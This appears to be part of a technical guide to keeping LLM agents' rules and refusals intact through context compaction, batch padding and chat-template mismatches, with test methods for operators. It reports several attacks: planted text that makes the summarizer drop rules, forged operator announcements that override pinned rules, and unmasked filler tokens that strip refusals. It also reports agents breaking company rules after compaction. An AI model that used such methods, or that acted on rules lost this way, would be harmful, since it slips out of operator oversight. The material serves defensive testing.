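| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Retention averaged 17% over all the methods tested, but ranged from 0% to 98%. The same model with the same prompt kept nearly all the rules in one kind of conversation and hardly any in another, so an operator can't assume that a retention rate from one application will hold in the next. GPT-5.4-mini also processed fewer and longer conversations, of about 220,000 tokens compared with 100,000 for the others.

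The chats were stitched together from many separate conversations, which may make them harder to summarize than real chats. To check the result on more natural material, Wang and colleagues collected 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues, along with the records of coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive. With gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt, calling the rule "an important constraint" raised its survival rate in the tool-use conversations from 9.1% to 22.0%. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions. Rules near the end of the conversation usually survived more often, and shorter conversations lost fewer rules. At 10,000 tokens, the best methods kept about 90% of the rules in the tool-use conversations.

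#### Lost rules and ignored rules

A rule can survive in the text without affecting what the model does. To measure behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. They expressed the remaining effect of the rule as

effective retention = (c_compacted − c_none) ÷ (c_restated − c_none)

Each c is the share of answers that followed the rule in one of three conditions: after compaction, in the full conversation without the rule, and with the rule added after the summary. For the Pi prompt on the tool-use conversations, the ratio is (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%.

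Compaction only partly explains the low figure. When the model received the entire tool-use conversation with the rule in its first message, it followed the rule only 65.1% of the time. Models evidently follow a distant rule much less reliably, even when it is still in the context. Using a larger context window and compacting less often would therefore solve only part of the problem. Putting the rule near the end of the prompt helps with both compaction and distance.

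The result also held without the two-answer format, in a test where the model could write freely and call tools. It followed six of the rules 73.4% of the time with the full conversation, 31.8% after compaction, and 99.7% when the rule came after the summary.

#### Learned refusals hold up better than written rules

A refusal learned in safety training does not depend on an instruction in the prompt, so it should survive compaction better than a rule stated only there. *Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) compared the two on nine tasks. Five involved company rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the organization. The other four involved actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

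In each session, the agent was given a rule, did ordinary work, and was then asked to break the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, so the main result did not require a model as judge. Seven models produced 1,323 episodes across all conditions. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation, and each model's figures are based on 27 episodes.

| Model | No rule stated | Rule in full view | After compaction |
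|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Compaction raised violations of the company rules by 50 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for the actions that models tend to refuse anyway. The increase was 62 points for external emails and zero for disclosing social security numbers. A standard test of harmful requests could therefore give the same result before and after compaction, even though the agent had lost the operator's rules.

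Chen also suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's rate was higher after compaction (16 of 27 episodes) than with no rule (10 of 27). That difference could be chance. There is much stronger evidence for the overall effect, as a larger run with five of the models found an increase of 37 points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43.

A judge found that the rule had survived in 90 compacted contexts and disappeared from 315. None of the 90 led to a violation, but 38% of the 315 did. When Chen edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1, the agent broke the rule 60% of the time if the summary omitted it and never if it was put back. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length was not the cause here, though it was part of the cause in Wang and colleagues' much longer conversations.

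The model writing the summary and the model acting on it both affected how often agents broke the company rules, though Chen concludes that only the first determines the outcome. Agents given GLM's summaries broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time, while GLM broke them 53% of the time when given DeepSeek's summary. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of episodes and Claude in 33%.

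The summaries in this experiment were deliberately short. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Operators who allow longer summaries may see less loss from a short session. Wang and colleagues' summaries were several hundred tokens long and still lost most rules, but they had to cover 100,000 tokens of conversation.

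Some other ways of shortening the history also led to violations. Keeping only the most recent turns did so in 38% of episodes, summarizing in stages in 36%, and writing an ordinary summary in 26%. Keeping the oldest and newest turns led to none, because the rule was in the oldest turn. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

These faults occur in common agent software too. With DeepSeek as the agent, violations rose to 65% with LangGraph's summarizing step, 95% with LangMem's, and 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages. Each test had 20 episodes.

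An outsider can make the loss more likely by planting text in a document that the agent reads. In Chen's tests on three models, the most effective planted text for each model led to violations in 65% to 100% of episodes. Developers should therefore treat the summarizing step as one more place where untrusted text can influence a model.

### Why task scores hide the loss

Developers usually choose a compaction method by checking whether the agent still completes its tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that task completion is a poor measure of whether rules are lost in compaction. They ran agents on long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

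Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same regardless of where compaction began, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and two at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting. No alternative method beat an ordinary summary.

The program-building tasks had three rules against cheating. The agent could not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. A judge checked how many of these rules each summary still stated.

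| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

GPT-5.4 thus kept its scores while losing more than half its rules. The agent can recover from most of a summary's omissions because its files are still on disk and show what it has built. But the rules appeared only in the first message, so once a summary omits them, the next summary has nothing to copy them from. The average number of missing rules grew from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Part of that growth may reflect the mix of models, since GPT-5.3-Codex both compacted most often at the lowest setting and dropped the most rules.

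The summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, which does not include the rules. Their study does not show that missing rules caused cheating, because the cheating they found began before the first compaction.

Real coding sessions have the same pattern. In 44 sessions between people and coding agents, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% average in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the two figures count different things. Over a third of the 269 constraints described features the user wanted as part of the task. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of those, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. An operator should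 test these two kinds of instruction separately, because a good average can hide the loss of instructions that restrict the agent.

### Extracting and pinning the rules

The remedy is to store the rules outside the conversation and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. Chen tested this on all seven models, and violations fell to 0%. The restored rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It did not make the agents overcautious. On three models, they completed 99% of similar but permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the ordinary conversation.

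Operators can often get this result without new software. When Chen put the rule in a system message that compaction left unchanged, violations did not rise. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user message, 45 from a memory entry and 33 from a tool's output. An operator's own rules therefore belong in the system message, provided that the agent software preserves it.

Users' rules are harder to protect because the software first has to find them. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. The list contained 90.3% to 95.1% of the rules, depending on the kind of conversation. When the list was added after the summary, the main model followed the rules 93.4% to 96.3% of the time. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

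A simpler alternative is to tell the summarizing model to preserve every rule. On the chat conversations, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with a Qwen model. The gain is useful, but both rates are still far below the 90.3% from the separate list.

Finding the rules is still the weak point. In chat conversations, the small model missed 17.3% of the rules about actions, such as bans on sending or deleting things. It also reads only user messages, so it misses rules in company documents. Extending it to documents and tool results would be risky, because an attacker could write a false rule there and the software would repeat it after every compaction. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend extracting rules from trusted user messages before any untrusted text enters the conversation. After each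 compaction, a model checks whether every pinned rule is still in the summary, and the software blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing.

A pinned rule is still only text, so other text can contradict it. Chen inserted a fake operator announcement into the recent conversation, claiming to replace the pinned rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and still reached 10% when the pinned text stated that nothing in the conversation could override it. This role confusion also weakens defences against forged turns.

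For actions that can't be undone, the software should enforce the rule, rather than relying on the model to follow it. A delete tool can require the user to press a button to confirm, whatever the model's context contains. Wang and colleagues' agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions despite a fresh reminder, and a confirmation step in the tool would have stopped all of those deletions.

### Padding a batch

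Suppose a server receives two requests for the invented model, "What is rain?" and "rain?". With the template, the first has ten tokens and the second has eight, so the server adds two filler tokens, written as 0, to the second.

| | Left padding | Right padding |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 2 5 420 57 964 19 3 2 6 | 1 2 5 420 57 964 19 3 2 6 |
| Second request | 0 0 1 2 5 964 19 3 2 6 | 1 2 5 964 19 3 2 6 0 0 |
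| Attention mask, second request | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| Positions, second request | – – 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 – – |

Both rows end in the generation prompt with left padding, but the second row ends in filler with right padding. Software that reads the last column would then predict the answer from a filler token, but safety training has taught the model to begin refusals after the generation prompt. Right padding is normal in training, where the reply is already in the sequence and the filler comes after it.

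The attention mask removes the filler from the model's calculations. In each attention head, the weight that one position gives to position j is

weight(j) = mask(j) × e^score(j) ÷ Σ mask(k) × e^score(k)

where the sum runs over all the positions it can attend to. A mask of 0 makes the filler's weight exactly zero. If the mask wrongly contains a 1, the filler takes a share of the weight and the real tokens get less. As a rough guide to scale, suppose all the scores were equal and the real prompt had 40 tokens. Eight visible filler tokens would then take 17% of the weight, and 128 would take 76%.

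The model also needs to know where each token stands in the sequence. With left padding, the server should count only the real tokens:

position = number of ones in the mask so far − 1

If it numbers the columns instead, the second request starts at position 2. Many current models use only the distance between tokens, so shifting every token by two places hardly affects them. The shift has more effect on a model that learned a separate vector for each position. Right padding can cause problems for both kinds of model, because an answer added after the padding may be numbered as if it began two places too far from the generation prompt.

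### When the model can see the filler

Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, measured what happens when the mask fails. They tested ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They put up to 128 filler tokens before each prompt and deliberately set the mask to treat them as real input. This simulates a known programming mistake, such as leaving out the attention mask in Hugging Face's library, which can make the model read the filler as text.

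The safety test used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with a guard model as judge. The wording of the requests stayed the same as the number of filler tokens changed. The model mostly refused with fewer than 32 filler tokens, but with 128 the attack succeeded on 155 of the 200 requests (77.5%).

If a server batches a 50-token question with a 400-token one, it adds 350 filler tokens to the shorter question. If that filler weakens the model's refusals, the same request could get a refusal when the server is quiet and a harmful answer when it is busy, depending on which other requests share the batch. The fault would be hard to reproduce, because the server adds no filler when an engineer repeats the question alone.

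Answer quality is an unreliable warning that a model has lost refusals. Both Llama-2 models and Qwen-1.8B deteriorated sharply from about four filler tokens. In one example, Llama-2-7B returned an empty answer with eight tokens and gibberish with 16, which an operator would notice quickly. Llama-3.1-8B was among the models that kept more of their quality, so an operator could more easily overlook its lost refusals. The Gemma models were barely affected and sometimes scored higher with filler.

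The filler also moved the models' activations, and the refusal direction changed by a similar amount. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about social stereotypes also became more biased in some categories and less biased in others.

The experiment shows that a masking error can remove refusals, but not how often real servers make that error or how it would affect other models' refusals. Gemma's answers stayed very stable, so its refusals might too. Operators can check their own server by sending a harmful test request alone, then in a batch with a much longer request, and comparing the probabilities of the first answer token. These should be the same apart from small rounding differences. An automatic comparison of token sequences will miss the fault unless it includes the masks, because the tokens are correct.

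Some serving programs avoid padding by joining requests end to end and recording where each one starts. This removes the padding error, but the program must still prevent one request from attending to another.

### When the end-of-turn token doubles as filler

Many models have no separate filler token, so developers reuse one that marks an ending. Himelstein and colleagues list this among the choices that can corrupt a model's output without an error message. The trouble starts in training. Suppose the reply to "rain?" is "Water.", with token numbers 512 and 13, and the invented model's end-of-turn token, 3, also serves as filler:

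1 2 5 964 19 3 2 6 512 13 3 3 3

The 3 after the 13 ends the assistant's turn, and the last two 3s are padding. The loss should include the first 3 and exclude the other two. But training software often identifies padding by its token ID, so it excludes every 3, and the model gets no training in ending its turn.

Once deployed, this model may keep writing after its answer is complete. After a refusal, it might write the user's next message itself and answer it. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so it probably does little to make this later text safe. A test that checks only the first sentence would record a successful refusal.

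The same shortcut can damage the attention mask. If the software hides every token 3, it also hides the one after the user's message, which is one of the template tokens just before the reply. The model then learns to refuse without seeing that token. In deployment, a request sent alone has no filler to hide, so the model sees the token, in the position where refusals are most sensitive to the format.

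The opposite mistake is to count all the filler in the loss. A 40-token refusal followed by 400 filler tokens would then train the model on ten times as many tokens of repeating the filler as of refusing.

The simplest fix is to give padding a token that is used for nothing else. If that isn't possible, the software should use each sequence's recorded length, not its token IDs, to build the attention mask and decide which tokens count toward the loss. Before a long training run, a developer can print one padded batch and check that the loss includes the assistant's real end-of-turn token, that the mask includes every real token, and that both exclude the padding.

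## Comparing the training and serving pipelines

Most format mismatches change the sequence of token IDs that the model receives. Before any user sends a message, an operator can compare that sequence with the one from training. Engineers made the same kind of comparison for app stores and banks years before chat models were common.

### Skew in older systems

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, defines training-serving skew as a difference between a model's performance in training and in use. It can arise because the two pipelines handle data differently, because the data change after training, or because the model's output affects the data it later receives. A format mismatch is an example of the first cause.

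The models in these older cases read features, which are single facts such as an app's rating or a customer's number of purchases. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that ranked apps in the Google Play store. A few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the store's serving logs. The store kept working despite this fault, so engineers found it only by comparing the logs with the training data for the same day. In an online experiment, removing the difference raised the install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%.

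Zinkevich reports a separate case at the same store, where refreshing a data table that had been out of date for six months also raised installs by 2%. Models tend to keep working on bad input, so their results get worse gradually, without alerting anyone.

At the digital bank Nubank, according to Almeida, such errors often begin when one team trains a model and another deploys it. The training code might count a customer's purchases over 30 days and the live code over 15, or one might record a missing value as "null" and the other as zero. Nubank logs the features behind each live decision, generates the training version of the same features, and matches the two by case number. For each feature and each day, it then calculates

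exact-match rate = cases with identical values ÷ cases compared × 100%

The bank can do this before launch by running a new model in "shadow mode", where the model receives real requests but nobody acts on its predictions. The comparison continues after launch, because other teams may change the services that supply the data.

### What carries over to language models

Zinkevich advises teams to use the same code in training and serving, and to avoid using a different programming language for each. Google's TFX system saved the data-preparation steps as part of the trained model. Including a chat template with the weights applies the same idea. OpenAI's harmony library goes further by providing one implementation for both writing prompts and reading the model's output.

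Zinkevich also recommends logging the features the model received, at least for a small share of requests. For a language model, the equivalent is the final list of token IDs. Logging only the original messages would not reveal a fault that arises after the server receives them.

Nubank ignores tiny numerical differences, such as those from rounding, because they hardly affect a prediction. Almeida's advice to do the same doesn't carry over to token numbers, because they are labels rather than quantities. In the invented model, 3 ends a turn and 4 marks the system role, so a difference of one is as serious as any other. The comparison should therefore require every token number to match.

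Requiring an exact match is realistic for prompts, because the template and tokenizer normally involve no randomness, but not for answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times and always picked its most likely token, yet produced 80 different outputs. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which token is most likely.

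### Kimi K2's missing generation prompt

The best-documented case with a language model is from 2025 and involves Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Moonshot's 4,000 test requests on a copy of the model served with vLLM 0.11.0. Many of the requests should lead to a tool call, in which the model uses other software, for example to search the web. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The vLLM copy made 248, of which 218 were valid.

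In most of the failed cases, the model continued the conversation in plain text. To test whether the template was responsible, the engineer rendered the prompts outside vLLM with the template function in Kimi's tokenizer, then sent the finished text to vLLM's completion interface, which adds no template. Most of the failures disappeared, though the weights and the serving program had not changed. The fault therefore had to be in how vLLM's chat interface applied the template.

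The add_generation_prompt setting makes the template open the assistant's turn. Kimi's template function accepted this setting only through a catch-all for extra arguments. For security, vLLM passed on only arguments that a function declared by name, so it dropped the setting without raising an error. Every prompt then ended after the user's message. Each program followed a reasonable rule, and the fault appeared only when they ran together. Moonshot fixed it by declaring the argument, and the engineer proposed changing vLLM to pass on standard template settings.

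Two smaller faults then appeared. The first occurred when an earlier assistant message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item, and Kimi's template, which was written for plain text, printed the list into the prompt, brackets included. This resembles Almeida's example of null and zero, since the two programs represented missing text differently. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

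The other fault was in the labels of past tool calls. Kimi's labels should look like "functions.search:0", but some conversations contained "search:0", and the model copied the shorter form. vLLM's parser couldn't read it and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming old labels before the model receives them, but the downloaded weights don't include this step.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before the fixes | vLLM after the fixes |
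|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The engineer's text gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, but the accompanying table and Moonshot's published results both give 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these errors by restricting which tokens the model can generate, but vLLM had no such restriction for Kimi at the time.

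The measured harm was to tool use, and nobody tested refusals. Refusals could plausibly have suffered too, because Leong and colleagues found that other models collect information about a harmful request in the tokens that were missing here. But a model that only continues the user's text may not give a harmful answer either, so the effect on safety is unknown.

A token comparison would have revealed the missing generation prompt and the printed list on the first run. It would have caught the unrenamed labels only if the reference prompts included Moonshot's renaming step. It would have missed the fault in the parser, which occurred after the model had answered.

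### Similar faults in other open models

In August 2025, users compared the gpt-oss template on OpenAI's Hugging Face page with the published format. They found that when the template wrote a past tool call into the prompt, it left out a control token that the model normally generates there. OpenAI's own library also left it out by default, and an OpenAI developer explained that callers had to add the token themselves because some tool calls don't use it. Sharing code between training and serving therefore doesn't prevent mismatches if the caller leaves out an argument. A settings file also left the token that ends a tool call off its list of stop tokens, and one user found that the model kept writing and went "off the rails". Comparing prompts can't catch this, so operators should also compare the lists of stop tokens.

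Another user reported that the template ended earlier answers with the wrong token, but the error was in OpenAI's guide, not the template. An operator who changed the template to match the guide would have created a mismatch, so the reference should come from working code rather than documentation.

Kimi K3, a later model, came with a Python program for formatting prompts but no chat template, so programs that rely on one, such as llama.cpp, had none to use. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's page for the model, a contributor reports that a volunteer's template appeared within hours, but that its output differed from the official program's in every conversation with tools. The contributor wrote a new template, and its output exactly matched the official program's on all 24,000 random conversations tested.

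Even so, another developer found that the new template crashed in two builds of llama.cpp whenever a tool result followed a tool call. The template had a field named "items", which already had a meaning in llama.cpp's template engine. The contributor had run 300 random conversations through this engine without noticing the problem. A match in one program, or even in one version of it, is therefore weak evidence of a match in another.

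The same discussion mentions that Kimi K3's official program silently skips any message whose role it doesn't recognise, a fault that matters more for safety. The skipped roles include "developer", which OpenAI now prefers to "system" for the operator's instructions in its interface. An operator who put safety rules in a developer message would lose all of them. An exact comparison would not reveal this, because an accurate copy of the program drops the message too. Operators therefore also need to check that the prompt contains the text of every message, apart from anything they remove on purpose.

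vllm-mlx, a serving program, had a fault like the one in the Kimi K2 case. It dropped template settings at several points between the request and the template, and a proposed fix passes them through. If a tokenizer rejects a setting, however, the fixed version removes it and tries again. This avoids a crash but allows the same kind of silent failure. For any setting that affects the format, it would be safer to stop with an error.

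### What vendor verifiers measure

People who use a model through someone else's service usually can't see its token numbers, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test that sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. Moonshot has published half of the requests so that others can run the test.

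The main score measures whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service:

precision = requests where both call a tool ÷ requests where the provider does

recall = requests where both call a tool ÷ requests where the official service does

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

After the fixes, the vLLM copy called a tool on 1,325 requests and the official service on 1,274. The published precision of 81.96% implies that 1,086 requests were in both groups, which gives an F1 of 83.6%. That is about as high as a copy can score, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Moonshot's repeated tests of its own service averaged 84%, and it accepts any F1 above 80% for this model.

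A second score, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose contents have the required structure. The table shows part of the results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025.

| Provider | Tool calls | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | (reference) | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | at least 80% | 96.7% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
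| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Four providers and plain copies run on vLLM and SGLang had schema accuracy between 72% and 76%. The similarity suggests a shared cause, probably the lack of any restriction on which tools the model can call. Nebius made only half as many tool calls as the official service, as one would expect from a prompt fault, though the scores alone can't establish the cause.

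These scores contain almost no information about safety. The test compares the reason each response ended and the contents of any tool call, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. A helpful answer, a refusal and a harmful answer can all end with the same reason, "stop". A provider whose copy of the model no longer refused any request could therefore still get a perfect score.

Moonshot has since built a broader test, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Its six parts cover sampling settings, two kinds of image task, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding, but none measures refusals. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can check their software before release. Adding harmful requests to these checks would be an easy way to find lost refusals before users do.

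MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tests providers of its models and includes a check for formatting. Some providers sort the fields of a tool's definition alphabetically before the model receives it. This makes no difference to ordinary software, but it changes the order of the tokens, which MiniMax warns can impair the model's understanding of complex tools. The check asks the model to recall the original order. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* lists 102 test conversations in its default set, so a provider can run it often.

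Behavioural tests also find faults that don't change the prompt and so wouldn't show up in a comparison of prompts. In January 2026, a copy of MiniMax-M2.1 served with vLLM passed 60% of MiniMax's language checks when one sampling setting was missing, compared with 90% when it was set.

#### Faults that an average hides

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hosted service may not be one fixed system. It can send requests to several copies of a model, only some of which may be faulty. Suppose that one copy in twenty lacks the generation prompt and never calls a tool, while the others match the official service with 84% precision and recall. Overall recall then falls to 79.8% and F1 to about 82%, so the provider still passes even though one user in twenty gets the broken copy.

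Their own method accounts for this by repeating its measurements and reporting the worst deviations separately from the average. In their tests, occasional large deviations coincided with lower scores on long command-line tasks but had little connection with scores on hard science questions. That makes sense, since a long task has more chances to reach a bad copy.

A provider could also cheat by recognising the requests from a public test, sending them to a correct copy of the model, and serving everyone else with a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues note that keeping the test requests secret only delays this, because a provider can learn them over time.

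Karvonen and colleagues offer a more sensitive check for anyone who can run a trusted copy of the model. The client asks the provider for an answer with the randomness turned off, then feeds the prompt and the answer to the trusted copy. For each token, the score is

difference = trusted copy's score for its own first choice − its score for the provider's token

With a shared source of randomness, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to detect heavily compressed weights almost perfectly. The main tests covered compression and sampling faults, not templates. The method should also detect a wrong template, because it changes the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but it could not identify which part of the system was at fault.

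### Building the comparison set

An operator who runs the server can skip these indirect methods and compare the two pipelines' token IDs directly. The comparison uses a fixed set of conversations, each chosen to expose a particular fault.

| Conversation | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| One question, no system message | The template adds a default system message, or the generation prompt is missing |
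| System message and one question | The system message disappears or arrives in the user's turn |
| Developer message and one question | The software drops a role it doesn't recognise |
| Three exchanges, with reasoning in the earlier answers | A turn has no end marker, or old reasoning is kept or deleted wrongly |
| Tools with unsorted fields, a tool call with empty text, and its result | The software reorders fields or prints an empty list |
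| Chinese, Arabic, accented letters and emoji | The tokenizer prepares text differently |
| Control-token names in a user message and in a tool result | User text becomes control tokens |
| Text with spaces and line breaks at both ends | The software trims or adds whitespace |
| A conversation longer than the limit | The software cuts the system message or the generation prompt |

The operator produces the reference lists with the code that prepared the safety-training examples, adding the generation prompt in place of the reply. Someone who downloaded the model can use the developer's official program instead. Both should record the versions of the template, tokenizer and libraries with the lists. Some settings also need fixed values. For example, the gpt-oss template writes the current date into the system message, so a reference list made on Monday would no longer match on Tuesday.

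Two of the rows need their own reference. Training code often converts control-token names into real control tokens, so a reference copied from its output would contain the fault the test is meant to find. The reference should instead use the content encoder from nameless tokenization, which turns those names into ordinary tokens. For the over-long conversation, the operator has to decide what the server should keep and build the reference from that, because the training code may have cut off the end.

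The operator then sends the conversations through the same chat interface that clients use and records the list just before the model reads it. Calling the template directly would miss faults like Kimi K2's, which arose between the interface and the template. vLLM can return this list, while other programs may need an extra line of logging. For each conversation, the test passes only if

r_i = s_i for every position i, and both lists have the same length

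where r is the reference list and s the server's. If several programs serve the model, each needs its own run. So does any second path through the same program, such as the one for images, because it may prepare prompts with different code.

#### Finding one missing token

An example conversation in the invented model has the system message "Answer briefly.", the question "What is rain?", the answer "Water." and the follow-up "rain?".

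| Source | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| Reference | 1 2 4 310 871 13 3 2 5 420 57 964 19 3 2 6 512 13 3 2 5 964 19 3 2 6 |
| Server | 1 2 4 310 871 13 3 2 5 420 57 964 19 3 2 6 512 13 2 5 964 19 3 2 6 |

The reference has 26 tokens and the server's list has 25. They agree up to position 18, the full stop after "Water". At position 19 the reference has a 3, which ends the assistant's turn, and the server has a 2, which starts the user's.

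Comparing the two lists position by position would show eight differences, because every token after the gap has moved one place to the left. A tool that aligns the lists first, such as diff, reports a single deletion. The tool should also print a few tokens on either side, which in this case show that the gap comes directly after an assistant message.

The operator next renders the same messages outside the server with the server's template file. If the 3 is missing there too, the template is at fault; otherwise the fault is in the surrounding software, as it was with Kimi K2's generation prompt. Here the template writes an end marker after system and user messages but not after assistant messages.

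A test with a single question would have passed, because it contains no earlier answer. Reading the conversation as text might not have revealed the problem either, since many programs hide control tokens when they display it. The list also ends in a correct generation prompt, so the model would probably still give sensible replies. The operator could find out whether the missing marker weakens refusals by measuring them with and without it, but adding the marker back is so easy that there is little reason to wait for the result.

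### Repeating the comparison

A match holds only for the versions that the operator tested. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) collected 929 real bugs from five programs for running language models, including vLLM and llama.cpp. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison whenever the serving program, tokenizer library, template or model file changes. This takes little time because the model generates almost no text. Moonshot's full vendor test, by contrast, takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

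The fixed set can't include every kind of conversation, so it is worth checking a sample of real requests as well. The server can render each sampled request a second time with the reference code and compare the two lists. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that a random sample of n requests contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one request in 500, a sample of 1,000 requests has about an 86% chance of including at least one affected request. The server can compare how the two pipelines format a request while it still holds that request, and log only the position and type of any difference to avoid storing private conversations. Before an upgrade, the operator can run the same comparison in shadow mode by sending copies of real requests to the new version and discarding its answers.

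Operators may leave such checks switched off. When Google first offered automatic validation in TFX, no product team had asked for it and few turned it on, according to Baylor and colleagues. Teams became interested only after a production fault that validation would have prevented. Google planned to turn it on by default. An operator can do the same here by having the release process stop whenever a token list differs from its reference. Someone must then approve new reference lists for any intended change, such as a corrected template, which is also the right time to measure refusals again.

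## Testing safety in the format that will be deployed

Matching token lists show that the server formats the tested conversations correctly, but not that the model still refuses harmful requests. Compressed weights, a faulty attention mask or a smaller number of experts can change refusals without changing the input tokens, and users will send conversations that the tests don't include. Some formatting differences do no harm, such as the templates from other models that Jiang and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B. To find out whether the deployed system is safe, the operator has to send it harmful requests and count the unsafe answers.

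### The same requests in every format

An operator who tests only the deployed format learns how often the model fails, but not whether the format causes the failures. The test therefore runs every request in several formats, with the same model version, sampling settings and judge.

| Format | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Training format | How well the model refuses in the layout it learned |
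| Training format, run a second time | How much the answers vary by chance |
| Deployed format, through the interface that clients use | How well the model refuses in service |
| Deployed format with one small error, such as a stray final space or a missing generation prompt | How much a likely mistake would cost |

The second run matters because a server can return different responses to identical input. If the responses to 12 requests change from safe to unsafe or back between two identical runs, 12 such changes between two formats are little evidence that the format caused them.

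To isolate the effect of formatting, all these runs must contain the same messages. The operator's system message should be tested in an additional run, because its wording can also change refusals. The small errors should be ones the operator's software could plausibly make. If one of them sharply raises the number of unsafe answers, the server should check for it every time it starts.

The test also needs harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones, such as how to store medicines safely in a house with children. A format that made the model refuse everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

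### A worked example

Suppose the operator sends the same 500 harmful requests in each format, and the model gives 10 unsafe answers in the training format and 25 in the deployed one.

| | Safe in deployed format | Unsafe in deployed format |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in training format | 470 | 20 |
| Unsafe in training format | 5 | 5 |

The 475 requests with the same result in both formats don't help to decide which format is worse. That leaves 25 requests, of which 20 became unsafe and 5 became safe. If the format made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 25 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5:

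p = 2 × [C(25,0) + C(25,1) + … + C(25,5)] ÷ 2^25 = 2 × 68,406 ÷ 33,554,432 ≈ 0.004

Here C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 25, and the 2 in front accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in 1,000. Comparing 10 in 500 with 25 in 500 without pairing gives a p of about 0.01. Pairing makes the test more sensitive here because some requests are harder to refuse than others, and the paired test compares each request only with itself.

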